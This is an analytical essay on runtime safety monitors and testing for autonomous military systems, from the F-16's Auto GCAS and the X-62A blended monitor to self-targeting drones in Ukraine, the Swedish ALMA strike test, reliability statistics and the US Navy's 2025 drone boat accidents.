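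*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The 98% is the developer's estimate, and the count of saves only partly supports it because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

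The designers of Auto GCAS wanted it first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. Because avoiding harm comes before preventing collisions, the system must not act when a supporting part has failed. If the navigation sensors fail, for instance, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. The aircraft can still hit the ground in all these conditions.

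The second priority reflects how pilots are expected to react to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic pull-up when no collision was near, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. Real emergencies are so rare that false fly-ups could outnumber rescues even if they seldom happened. If one flight in 100,000 were about to hit the ground and the system pulled up needlessly on one in 10,000, pilots would experience ten false fly-ups for every rescue.

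The laboratory's page lists the number of rescues but not of unwanted activations, so it doesn't show whether the designers met this aim in service. Air Force Reserve Command reports that a test squadron tries out fixes for Auto GCAS faults found in the field. To judge such a monitor, a buyer needs the number of rescues, crashes it failed to prevent and needless activations, along with the hours flown.

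### How early to intervene

In a 1995 study of when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and recovered when they felt they had to. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited without scraping the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation doesn't count as a nuisance.

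For the aircraft sinking at 100 metres per second, 1.5 seconds is 150 metres of height. The monitor must act above 227 metres to save the aircraft and below 377 metres to avoid bothering the pilot. The same calculation, with the same pull and a one-second delay, gives a range for other sink rates:

| Sink rate | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the delay | Lowest height at which to act | Highest height without a nuisance |
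|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 32 m | 50 m | 82 m | 157 m |
| 100 m/s | 127 m | 100 m | 227 m | 377 m |
| 200 m/s | 510 m | 200 m | 710 m | 1,010 m |

Doubling the sink rate roughly triples the height the monitor needs. The range also limits how wrong the aircraft's data can be. If the measured height above the ground may be 50 metres too high, the monitor at 100 m/s has to act by the time the measured height falls to 277 metres, which is still below 377. If the error may be 200 metres, it has to act by 427 metres and will interrupt alert pilots. Better maps and sensors therefore give a pilot more freedom without reducing safety.

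Pilots can also choose between Auto GCAS's normal mode and a minimum mode, which shrinks the buffers for low flying but gives less protection. Being able to choose the mode, or turn the system off, made pilots trust it more.

An abrupt switch to a backup is not the only way to intervene. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on the X-62A in September 2024 that blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

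command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how much room a recovery would leave, and β is a number the designer chooses. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If h is in metres and β is 0.01, the backup has 5% of the control when h is 300 metres and 37% when h is 100 metres. Raising β to 0.03 cuts the backup's share at 100 metres to 5%, but most of the transfer then happens over the last few dozen metres.

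A human pilot flew the tests and tried to break the limits. These included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the edge of a permitted area, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The monitor completed all 14 test points over five flights, and in the results the paper presents, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and never left the permitted area.

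Although the monitor capped the command at 4 g, the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the software's simplified model. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the aircraft only as far as the model matches it. Singletary also heads a company that develops this kind of software, which is a reason to want independent tests.

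In the flights, when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the blend shifted between the pilot's and the backup's commands. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority. The monitor also began to act earlier than necessary near the floor. Blending makes the jet's behaviour after an intervention harder to predict than a switch to the backup would, because an observer has to know what the pilot is commanding as well as the backup manoeuvre.

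### Aircraft without a safety pilot

ACE was partly preparation for uncrewed aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said its successes had contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets. Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force was planning more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. Kendall argued that a person may supervise such an aircraft but will lose the fight if they try to intervene, because even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act. If he is right, a human veto is too slow for dogfights, as it nearly was for the Patriot crews, and any check has to be automatic.

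An uncrewed aircraft can use a monitor like the X-62A's, but it has no safety pilot on board to take over as the last step of recovery. A remote operator can take over only while the radio link works. Without a link, the backup has to leave the aircraft in a state it can maintain on its own. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft, which can't hover, circle in clear airspace. But an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so it also needs a safe way to land or end the flight.

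Such an aircraft may also need monitors for more than its height, and each limit that engineers add makes the monitor more complex. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for drones with four layers, which check that the aircraft is stable and that its steering commands, route and assigned tasks are safe. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but they may require conflicting manoeuvres at the same moment. If a drone is about to hit a hillside and cross into forbidden airspace, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up over the hill and into that airspace. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take much more money and time.

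DARPA and the Air Force have since moved from the one X-62A to standard F-16s in the VENOM project. They automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software", according to DARPA. Keeping the old software intact separates it from the learned agent, as the X-62A's design does. Separation alone doesn't stop a dangerous command, so something in the aircraft still has to check each command and be able to override it. For an uncrewed fighter, a report of safe flights is hard to interpret unless the testers also explain what replaced the safety pilot and how often it intervened.

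If a drone's backup manoeuvre is always the same, an enemy who learns it can chase the drone towards the ground, wait for the pull-up and aim where the drone must go. Designers could have the monitor choose at random among several verified manoeuvres, provided that each was still safe at that moment. The monitor would then have to intervene earlier, while more than one safe manoeuvre remained.

### Limits that a monitor cannot measure

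Hobbs and colleagues stress that run time assurance provides safety, not reliability. If an agent dived at the ground on every flight, a perfect monitor would always save the aircraft, but the aircraft would never complete a mission. The monitor also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for hackers. They therefore advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job.

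A more basic restriction is that someone must be able to write the limit as a quantity the machine can measure. To avoid the ground, this is the aircraft's height minus the lowest permitted height, which must never be negative. For two aircraft in formation, it may be the distance between them minus 30 metres. Some rules for weapons have the same form. A monitor can check whether a target is inside a permitted area, whether a friendly aircraft with a known position is in the line of fire, and how many shots the weapon has left.

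No such measure can show whether a person is a lawful target. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals, and a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, although he wears the same uniform. The answer depends on who people are, what they are doing and sometimes what they intend. Engineers could train a second neural network to judge this, but it would be as hard to verify as the first, and could make the same mistakes if it learned from similar images.

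A weapon has a simple backup, which is not to fire. This option is available at almost every moment before a shot and needs no calculation of height or speed, but it lacks a trigger. A monitor that blocks every doubtful shot needs a measure of doubt, and one that blocks every shot until a person approves it depends on what that person can see and how long they have to look. A monitor can reliably confine an attack to a chosen area and period, but it can't protect a civilian who is in that area at that time.

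## Attack drones that lose their radio link

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over from the software at any moment. A small attack drone has nobody on board, so its operator can intervene only while the radio link works. In Ukraine, both armies jam that link by transmitting radio noise on the frequencies that enemy drones use. The most common strike drone there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap machine derived from racing drones and steered by a pilot watching video from its camera. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarizing a Forbes article, reports that jamming brings down at least half of them before they reach their targets. The Christian Science Monitor reports that jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment but have become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

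A jammer beside the target interferes more as the drone approaches, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and the jammer transmits with the same power as the pilot, the drone receives both signals at equal strength halfway there. At 100 metres from the target, the drone is 99 times farther from the pilot than from the jammer, and the jammer's signal is about 9,800 times stronger. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when small corrections decide whether the drone hits.

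Pilots can avoid radio by steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. An enemy cannot jam such a drone, as StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) notes, and a person still makes every decision. But the drone can fly no further than its cable, so the pilot has to stay within that distance of the target. This is dangerous because pilots have become prime targets, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Software that finishes the attack without a pilot avoids both the range limit and the danger to pilots.

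### What the user gains and loses

In a hypothetical case, a remotely piloted drone has a 30% chance of keeping its radio link and, if it does, a 70% chance of hitting its target. It therefore succeeds on 21% of flights (0.30 × 0.70). An autonomous drone is less accurate than the pilot, but it needs no link and hits its target on 60% of flights.

| | Remotely steered | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 drones | 21 | 60 |
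| Drones needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit | 13 | 4 |
| Best Brier score for forecasting a hit | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Best Brier score if the forecaster knows whether the link will hold | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The second row assumes that each flight's result is independent of the others. If one jammer covers the target, all 13 remotely steered drones may lose their links together, and the commander would need many more.

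The autonomous drone is nearly three times as reliable as the remotely steered one, so a commander who wants the target destroyed should choose it, even though its result is harder to predict. A prediction that the remotely steered drone will miss will usually be right. Measuring the jamming can improve that prediction, because in this example a remotely steered drone that loses its link never hits, but it does not help predict whether the autonomous drone will hit.

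The Brier score also measures only whether the drone hits its target, not what else it may hit. Of 100 autonomous drones, 40 miss. Suppose 30 of those hit bare ground and ten hit something that the software mistook for the target. Then one in seven drones that hit an object hit the wrong one. A pilot watching the video might have noticed some of these mistakes in time. Without a link, the commander may not learn of them afterwards. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that such weapons may leave no operator log or video. An army that cannot see where its drones went cannot count their failures properly, so it may misjudge how reliable they are.

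The advantage of autonomy depends on how much jamming there is. In this example, remote control succeeds more often than autonomy when more than 86% of links survive, as they might against an enemy with few jammers. A drone can also combine the two, so that a pilot steers until the link fails and software then takes over. That raises the success rate to 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 63%. If the pilot picks the target before the link fails, the user also still mostly knows what the drone will hit.

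### Locking on to a target and choosing one

Most of the autonomy in Ukraine's attack drones consists of tracking and hitting a target that the pilot has chosen. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software stores its appearance, finds it again in each new camera image and steers towards it until impact. If the link fails on the way, the drone continues towards the marked object. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025 after losing contact. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalls attacking what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away, which he says he could not have hit without the extra guidance.

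The technique spread quickly. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser in Ukraine's defence ministry. According to her report, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. Short-range FPV drones received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art.

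Locking on from further away protects the drone against more of the jamming, but leaves more time between the pilot's decision and the strike. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, during which a person can walk about 20 metres. It covers two kilometres in 100 seconds, during which a person can walk about 140 metres. A pilot who locks on to a truck from two kilometres away can be fairly sure which truck the drone will hit, but not who will be standing beside it.

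The user of a drone that selects its own target gives it an area to search and a category of object to attack. The drone's software compares its camera images with categories it has learned from thousands of other images. The user can describe the target in advance but can't pick out a particular object. If three trucks are in the area, the user doesn't know which one the drone will attack, or whether it will mistake a farmer's tractor for a truck. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that the Israeli loitering munition Harpy has selected its own targets since the 1990s. However, Harpy looks for radar transmissions, a far narrower category than objects that resemble a truck.

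### Hit rates from Ukraine

Several people have given figures for the benefits of AI guidance, but most of them build, buy or promote the technology. Yaroslav Azhnyuk heads The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes the TFL-1 guidance module. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, he says the module makes strikes two to four times more effective and adds 10% to the cost. An RBC-Ukraine article on AI-guided drones quotes a pilot with the call sign Jazz, who said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

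| Who made the claim | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian official in July 2024, in The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| People whom Bondar interviewed for CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Developers, in Euromaidan Press | Not stated | 80% |
| The maker of TFL-1, in UNITED24 Media | Not stated | 2–4 times the usual rate |
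| Jazz, a pilot, in RBC-Ukraine | Not stated | About 50% of 20 strikes |

The highest figures come from developers and from a prediction, while the people who fly the drones are more cautious. The commander of the Typhoon drone unit, who goes by Michael, told Forbes that field tests had produced mixed results. Forbes concluded that human pilots were still better.

Some of the differences may come from what each person counted. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 50 before they can lock on, and the other 50 lock on, of which 40 hit. A developer can truthfully report a hit rate of 80% for drones that locked on, while the army's hit rate for all launches is 40%. Definitions of a hit also vary. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, which may be close enough to injure soldiers in the open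 but not to stop a tank.

The CSIS report states that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the percentages it gives work out to anywhere from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%). Multiples are also hard to interpret without a starting rate. A fourfold improvement would take a novice who hits 10% of the time to 40%, but a unit that already hits 50% of the time can at most double its rate.

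Jazz's figure is the only one in the table that comes with a number of strikes, and the sample is small. Ten of 20 strikes hit, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73% for the true rate. The software might have done no better than the ordinary pilots of 2024, or it might have nearly reached the rates in the CSIS report. AI guidance quite likely raises the hit rate under heavy jamming, because the mechanism is simple and the claims all agree on the direction of the effect. The size of the increase will remain unknown until someone publishes the launches, the conditions and the misses together.

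### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

According to a report from June 2026, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers without any human deciding to attack. Small Wars Journal places this test around the middle of 2024.

The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes such drones and has an interest in their reputation. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If that is accurate, the users predicted the effect well, but only because they chose a place where they expected to find only enemy soldiers. A drone that attacked every person it saw would have produced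 the same result, so the test gives no evidence that the software could tell a soldier from a civilian. McAuliffe adds that, according to some reports, the drones followed a preset programme, which raises doubts about whether they selected their own targets.

### A gas station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence about the Russian drone that killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer, people had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where software was to choose the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank. It crashed into a wall on the way and exploded.

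Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons Ukrainian investigators believe the drone worked alone. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group transmitted radio signals. The investigators found Jetson Orin computers, made by the American company Nvidia, inside such drones, with images of the terrain for navigation. They also said the code showed which kinds of objects the software had learned to attack.

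The missing antenna is good evidence that no operator was steering, but a drone that flies blindly to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Only the code shows that the software selected anything, and the public knows about the code through Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

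Headlines called the drone fully autonomous (Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026), while McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy because people picked the gas station. Both descriptions are incomplete because a drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. This one navigated and chose its aim point alone, but people decided to attack a civilian gas station. An operator with a video link might have steered around the wall, but there is no reason to think they would have spared the people there, since local air defence officials say that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks.

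The strike also shows why a hit rate is a poor measure of harm. A tester who counted hits on propane tanks would record this flight as a failure. The people who launched the drone could have predicted its route and type of target quite well without knowing that it would explode against a wall.

### What Bondar concluded

Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with self-targeting software. She called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Defense Daily reports that months later, at a webinar (probably CSIS's *Unmanned Systems, U.S. Drone Investment, and Lessons from Ukraine*, on 30 November 2026), she said that technology for drones that operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise.

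Bondar's two statements are compatible. One strike proves that a drone can attack without an operator, but not that it will usually find the right target. Russia was still testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia, and Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, described Ukraine's self-targeting drones in Crimea as tests too. Some in the industry are more optimistic. Resilience Media's *Ukraine’s autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale* opens with the claim that reliable autonomy for drones "is rapidly becoming a solved problem". But *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and others, finds that drones still need considerable help from their pilots. An engineer told RBC-Ukraine that reliable performance is "extremely difficult", above all when a drone without advanced optics has to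 recognise soldiers on foot. This evidence fits Bondar's judgement better than the claim that the problem is nearly solved.

### The Swedish ALMA test

Testers on a range can observe drone behaviour that nobody can record at the front. At a demonstration in Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026, a drone flew over snow, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme run by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. The drone's software, from the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems, used small object-recognition networks rather than a language model.

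People set the mission's parameters and the map beforehand, and one of them pressed a button to start. A pilot stood by to take over but never had to, according to TechRadar. The drone handled detection, location, ranking, steering and release by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that it searched for about 200 seconds and finished in under 320. The article also reports that the human-set parameters were to engage an armored engineering vehicle. If so, people had chosen the type of target and the drone found an example of it, which makes its ranking less significant than it might appear.

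Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a ranking works in a similar system, which the company tested at Karlskoga in what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. The software scores every object it has detected with a weighted formula that can take in the object's class, the number of sightings and the software's confidence. Users can change the criteria for each mission. The article does not give the weights, but an invented version shows the effect. Let the score be an importance that people set, multiplied by the software's confidence:

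| | Importance | Confidence in clear air | Score in clear air | Confidence in fog | Score in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering vehicle | 10 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Truck | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

In clear air the drone attacks the engineering vehicle. If fog obscures only that vehicle, the drone attacks the truck instead, although nobody has changed its instructions. The users could prevent this by raising the engineering vehicle's importance to 20, which would make its score in fog 10. The choice would then be easier to predict, but the drone would also pursue a doubtful sighting of an engineering vehicle rather than a truck it had recognised clearly.

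A mistake in recognition can also spread to other functions. The drone in Scaleout's article has no distance sensor, so it works out how far away an object is from its known size and its apparent size in the image:

distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle appears 60 pixels wide. If the software takes it for a type that is 6 metres wide, it computes a distance of 100 metres. If the vehicle is a 4-metre car seen from the side, it is only 67 metres away. The drone has then misjudged both what the object is and where it is from the same image.

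When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. This lets it continue the attack after a tree blocks its view, but a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 150 metres in half a minute, and the drone may find a similar vehicle there instead.

Scaleout reports that its position estimates came within one or two metres of the true position, and that the computer processed each image in about 30 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 0.6 metres in that time. Scaleout also says that heavy fog made detection harder for its software. It does not report the number of flights or the share that succeeded.

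The public evidence for the ALMA strike is one successful mission. According to TechRadar, BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike. The drone did not need its radio link, but the link stayed up throughout the mission, so the test did not expose the drone to jamming.

### How many successes are enough

Statistics can show how much one success is worth. Suppose a drone's true reliability is R and each flight is independent. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the reliability is at least R need enough flights for that chance to fall to 5% or less. For any confidence level, the number of flights without a failure is

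n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

rounded up to the next whole number. For a reliability of 90%, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.90) is 28.4, so testers need 29 successes.

| Successes without a failure | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The 95% refers to the test, in which a drone that is less than 90% reliable has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 flights in a row. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, requires about ten times as many flights, for the same reason that the Army would have needed about 3,000 hours without an incident from SWORDS.

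A single successful flight supports a claim of only 5% reliability. The ALMA drone may be far more reliable, and its engineers certainly know more than the public, but an outsider can't tell from one flight. Even the 5% figure assumes the published flight was the only attempt. A company whose drone succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and could then publish only that success.

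If one flight fails, testers need 46 flights in all, rather than 29, to support a claim of 90% reliability, and 473, rather than 299, to support a claim of 99%. They also have to set the number of flights beforehand, because a team that keeps flying until the results look good will eventually approve a drone that is not reliable enough.

### Success at what, and where

The formula applies only to the conditions in which the test flights took place. Suppose a drone succeeds 99% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in fog. Testers who fly only on clear days have a 75% chance of recording 29 successes in a row, enough to support a claim of 90% reliability. If 40% of the drone's missions then take place in fog, its overall success rate will be 79% (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.50).

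Testing each condition separately takes many more flights. Four kinds of weather, three types of target, and jamming either on or off make 24 combinations. Testers would need 29 successes in each, or 696 flights in total, to support a 90% success rate in every combination. Ten drones that fly together on one afternoon also provide much less evidence than ten separate tests, because they share the same software, light and terrain.

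An enemy deliberately changes the conditions. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview with the Ukrainian analyst Maksym Savanevskyi, discusses dummy targets as a defence against AI guidance. According to the CSIS report, AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage, but recognition software needs constant new data from the battlefield to stay accurate as the enemy adapts. Each retrained version must be tested again, and a version that kept learning after deployment would always change before testing could finish.

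The formula also depends on what the testers call a success. Watching a drone hit an armoured vehicle 299 times does not show testers whether it would attack a bus, just as Patriot's interceptions of target missiles gave almost no information about how it would treat friendly jets. To support the claim that a drone attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets, testers need to see it meet 2,995 such vehicles without attacking any. The ALMA drone passed over several objects that it had ranked below the engineering vehicle, but this does not show that it would have left them alone if the engineering vehicle had not been there.

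### Simulation and expert knowledge

Few armies will fly thousands of live attacks, so developers use simulation. In Janes, Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition UK, which develops software for drone swarms, calls simulation "a key accelerator". If each virtual mission lasts 320 seconds, about as long as the ALMA flight, 2,995 of them take 266 hours on one computer and under three hours on a hundred. Developers can also simulate situations that would be dangerous to stage, such as a crowd beside the target.

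The result is accurate only if the simulated world is realistic. If its fog is too thin, simulating another million flights will only repeat the error. A small number of real flights can reveal such an error, because refuting a simulator takes far fewer flights than establishing high reliability. Suppose the simulator predicts 95% success in fog, and a real drone hits on only 12 of 20 foggy flights. That would be almost impossible if the prediction were right, so the team knows it has to correct the simulated fog. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding conditions in which the drone may fail, which the testers can then try on the range. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon invest in test environments and in red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to make a system fail.

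Expert knowledge can also reduce the number of flights. Engineers may know that cold weakens the battery but doesn't affect how the drone ranks targets, so testers don't have to combine every temperature with every type of vehicle. Testers can also test functions separately. If a mission needs detection, steering and release, and these fail independently, 29 successful trials of each support the same 90% for the whole mission as 29 complete flights, and testers can run most of the trials on a bench without explosives. But separate tests miss failures in which one function's error causes another's, such as when a wrong label leads to a wrong distance.

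A statistician can also count prior knowledge as successful flights. If engineers have good reason to treat their experience with an earlier model as equivalent to 20 successful flights, nine successes with the new drone bring the total to 29. But if the new drone has a different camera, the earlier successes may not count, and nine successes alone support a reliability of only 72%.

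## Failures in the United States Navy's drone boat tests of 2025

In 2025, the United States Navy tested groups of small uncrewed boats off California. It encountered several failures that arose between machines, which tests of one drone at a time cannot reveal. Much of the testing was for Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones quickly. The boats included the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by BlackSea Technologies, and the Corsair, built by its rival Saronic. L3Harris and Anduril supplied competing software that lets a GARC steer itself.

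### Three incidents

In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 boats that ran Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril had misguided the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

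The number of boats that stopped is uncertain. Sherwood News' *WSJ*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that more than a dozen did, which would fit if only some of the 30 stopped. Anduril said that several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, defended an autonomous boat that had correctly stopped after a faulty command, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). If he meant this incident, the fault lay in the command and the boats responded as designed. It remains unclear what the inputs were and why the boats rejected them.

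On 23 June, support boats were towing GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor. The GARCs' engines were in neutral and their autonomy software was off, because the safety rules allowed it to run only well out to sea. One GARC lurched forward while still tied to its towboat, then weaved from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The GARC turned back and sped towards the overturned boat. A second captain steered his boat into its path, and a third towboat picked up the man in the water. He escaped serious injury.

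Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the fullest account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomous mode. In that mode, L3Harris's software had to keep the GARC 80 metres from every other object. The GARC probably couldn't follow this rule while the tow rope joined it to the other boat. If the rope was 20 metres long, for example, no manoeuvre could have put 80 metres between the boats, and the software would have kept manoeuvring the GARC. This doesn't explain why the GARC turned back, which Manson says is unclear. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee.

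The Navy's information warfare command told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. It also declined to confirm that the boat was a GARC. In April the Navy had announced that authorised personnel would control the boats remotely in the harbours (Verbis, 2025, *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors*). The towboat captain, who was in the most danger, had no way to take control of the drone boat.

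In July one boat stalled during a test meant to showcase the Navy's drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published its investigation in August. Saronic built one boat and BlackSea the other, but Reuters does not say which company's boat was moving. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a motionless grey boat and a black one approaching it at high speed.

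One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. It is therefore unclear what command the moving boat was following in July, or whether its sensors detected the stalled boat.

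### More boats, more interactions

A stalled boat becomes an obstacle when another boat is heading towards it. Five boats form 10 pairs that could interfere with each other in this way, and 30 boats form 435. Suppose that each pair has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of a harmful interaction, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful interaction in a day is then 1% for five boats and 35% for 30. A commander could divide the 30 boats into six groups of five and keep the groups well apart. That leaves 60 pairs and reduces the risk to 6%, but the groups can no longer help each other.

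Counting pairs of boats understates the work for testers because each boat also has several modes. If a boat can be self-driving, remotely steered, idle or under tow, two boats have 16 combinations of modes. A team that has tested only two self-driving boats has tried one of the 16. The July collision apparently involved a moving boat and an idle one. The June accident involved a boat that was self-driving and under tow at once, a state that is not among the four modes listed.

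Software from different makers adds further combinations. Three types of boat and four autonomy products can be paired in 12 ways, and each pairing needs its own connection between the boat's controls and the software. With a common standard, engineers only have to check seven products against it, but two companies may still interpret it differently. If one company's software keeps a boat moving during radio silence and another's stops it, both products can pass their own tests and the boats can still collide.

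### Many simple boats with the same fault

A fleet of simple boats can keep operating after losing one, whereas a navy that relies on one complex ship loses everything if that ship fails. This supports robot engineers' old preference for many simple machines, but the advantage depends on the boats failing separately.

In a hypothetical mission, the Navy sends 30 boats and needs at least 20 of them to work. Each boat works on 90% of days. If the boats fail independently, the mission succeeds on more than 99.9% of days, because an average of three boats fail and the mission fails only if more than ten do. Suppose instead that all 30 run the same software, and a fault in it stops the whole fleet on 5% of days. Each boat still works on 90% of days overall, but the mission succeeds on only 95%. One complex ship that worked on 95% of days would be just as reliable, and sending 60 boats with the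 same software would not help.

Using two software products, each on 15 boats, might not solve this. Suppose each product has a fault that stops its 15 boats on 5% of days, and the two faults occur independently.

| | Mission needs 20 of 30 boats | Mission needs 10 of 30 boats |
|---|---|---|
| Boats fail independently | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One software product, with a shared fault | 95% | 95% |
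| Two software products, each with its own shared fault | 90% | 99.7% |

If the mission needs 20 boats, using two products makes it less reliable, because a fault in either one leaves at most 15 boats working. Using two products helps only when half the fleet is enough. It also adds the interfaces described above, and the products' faults may not be independent if both companies relied on the same map or satellite signal.

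### What a boat should do when something fails

The boats that idled in May followed a common rule for machines, which is to stop when something goes wrong. Stopping prevented them from running out of control, but it also left them adrift among other vessels. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the boat is and what is near it, so designers have to specify the response for each situation. Some possible rules are:

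| Situation | Effect of stopping at once | Possible safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in open water | The boat drifts | Stop and report its position |
| Ahead of other boats at speed | The next boat may hit it | Warn the others and slow gradually |
| In a shipping lane | It blocks the lane | Leave slowly, if it can still steer |
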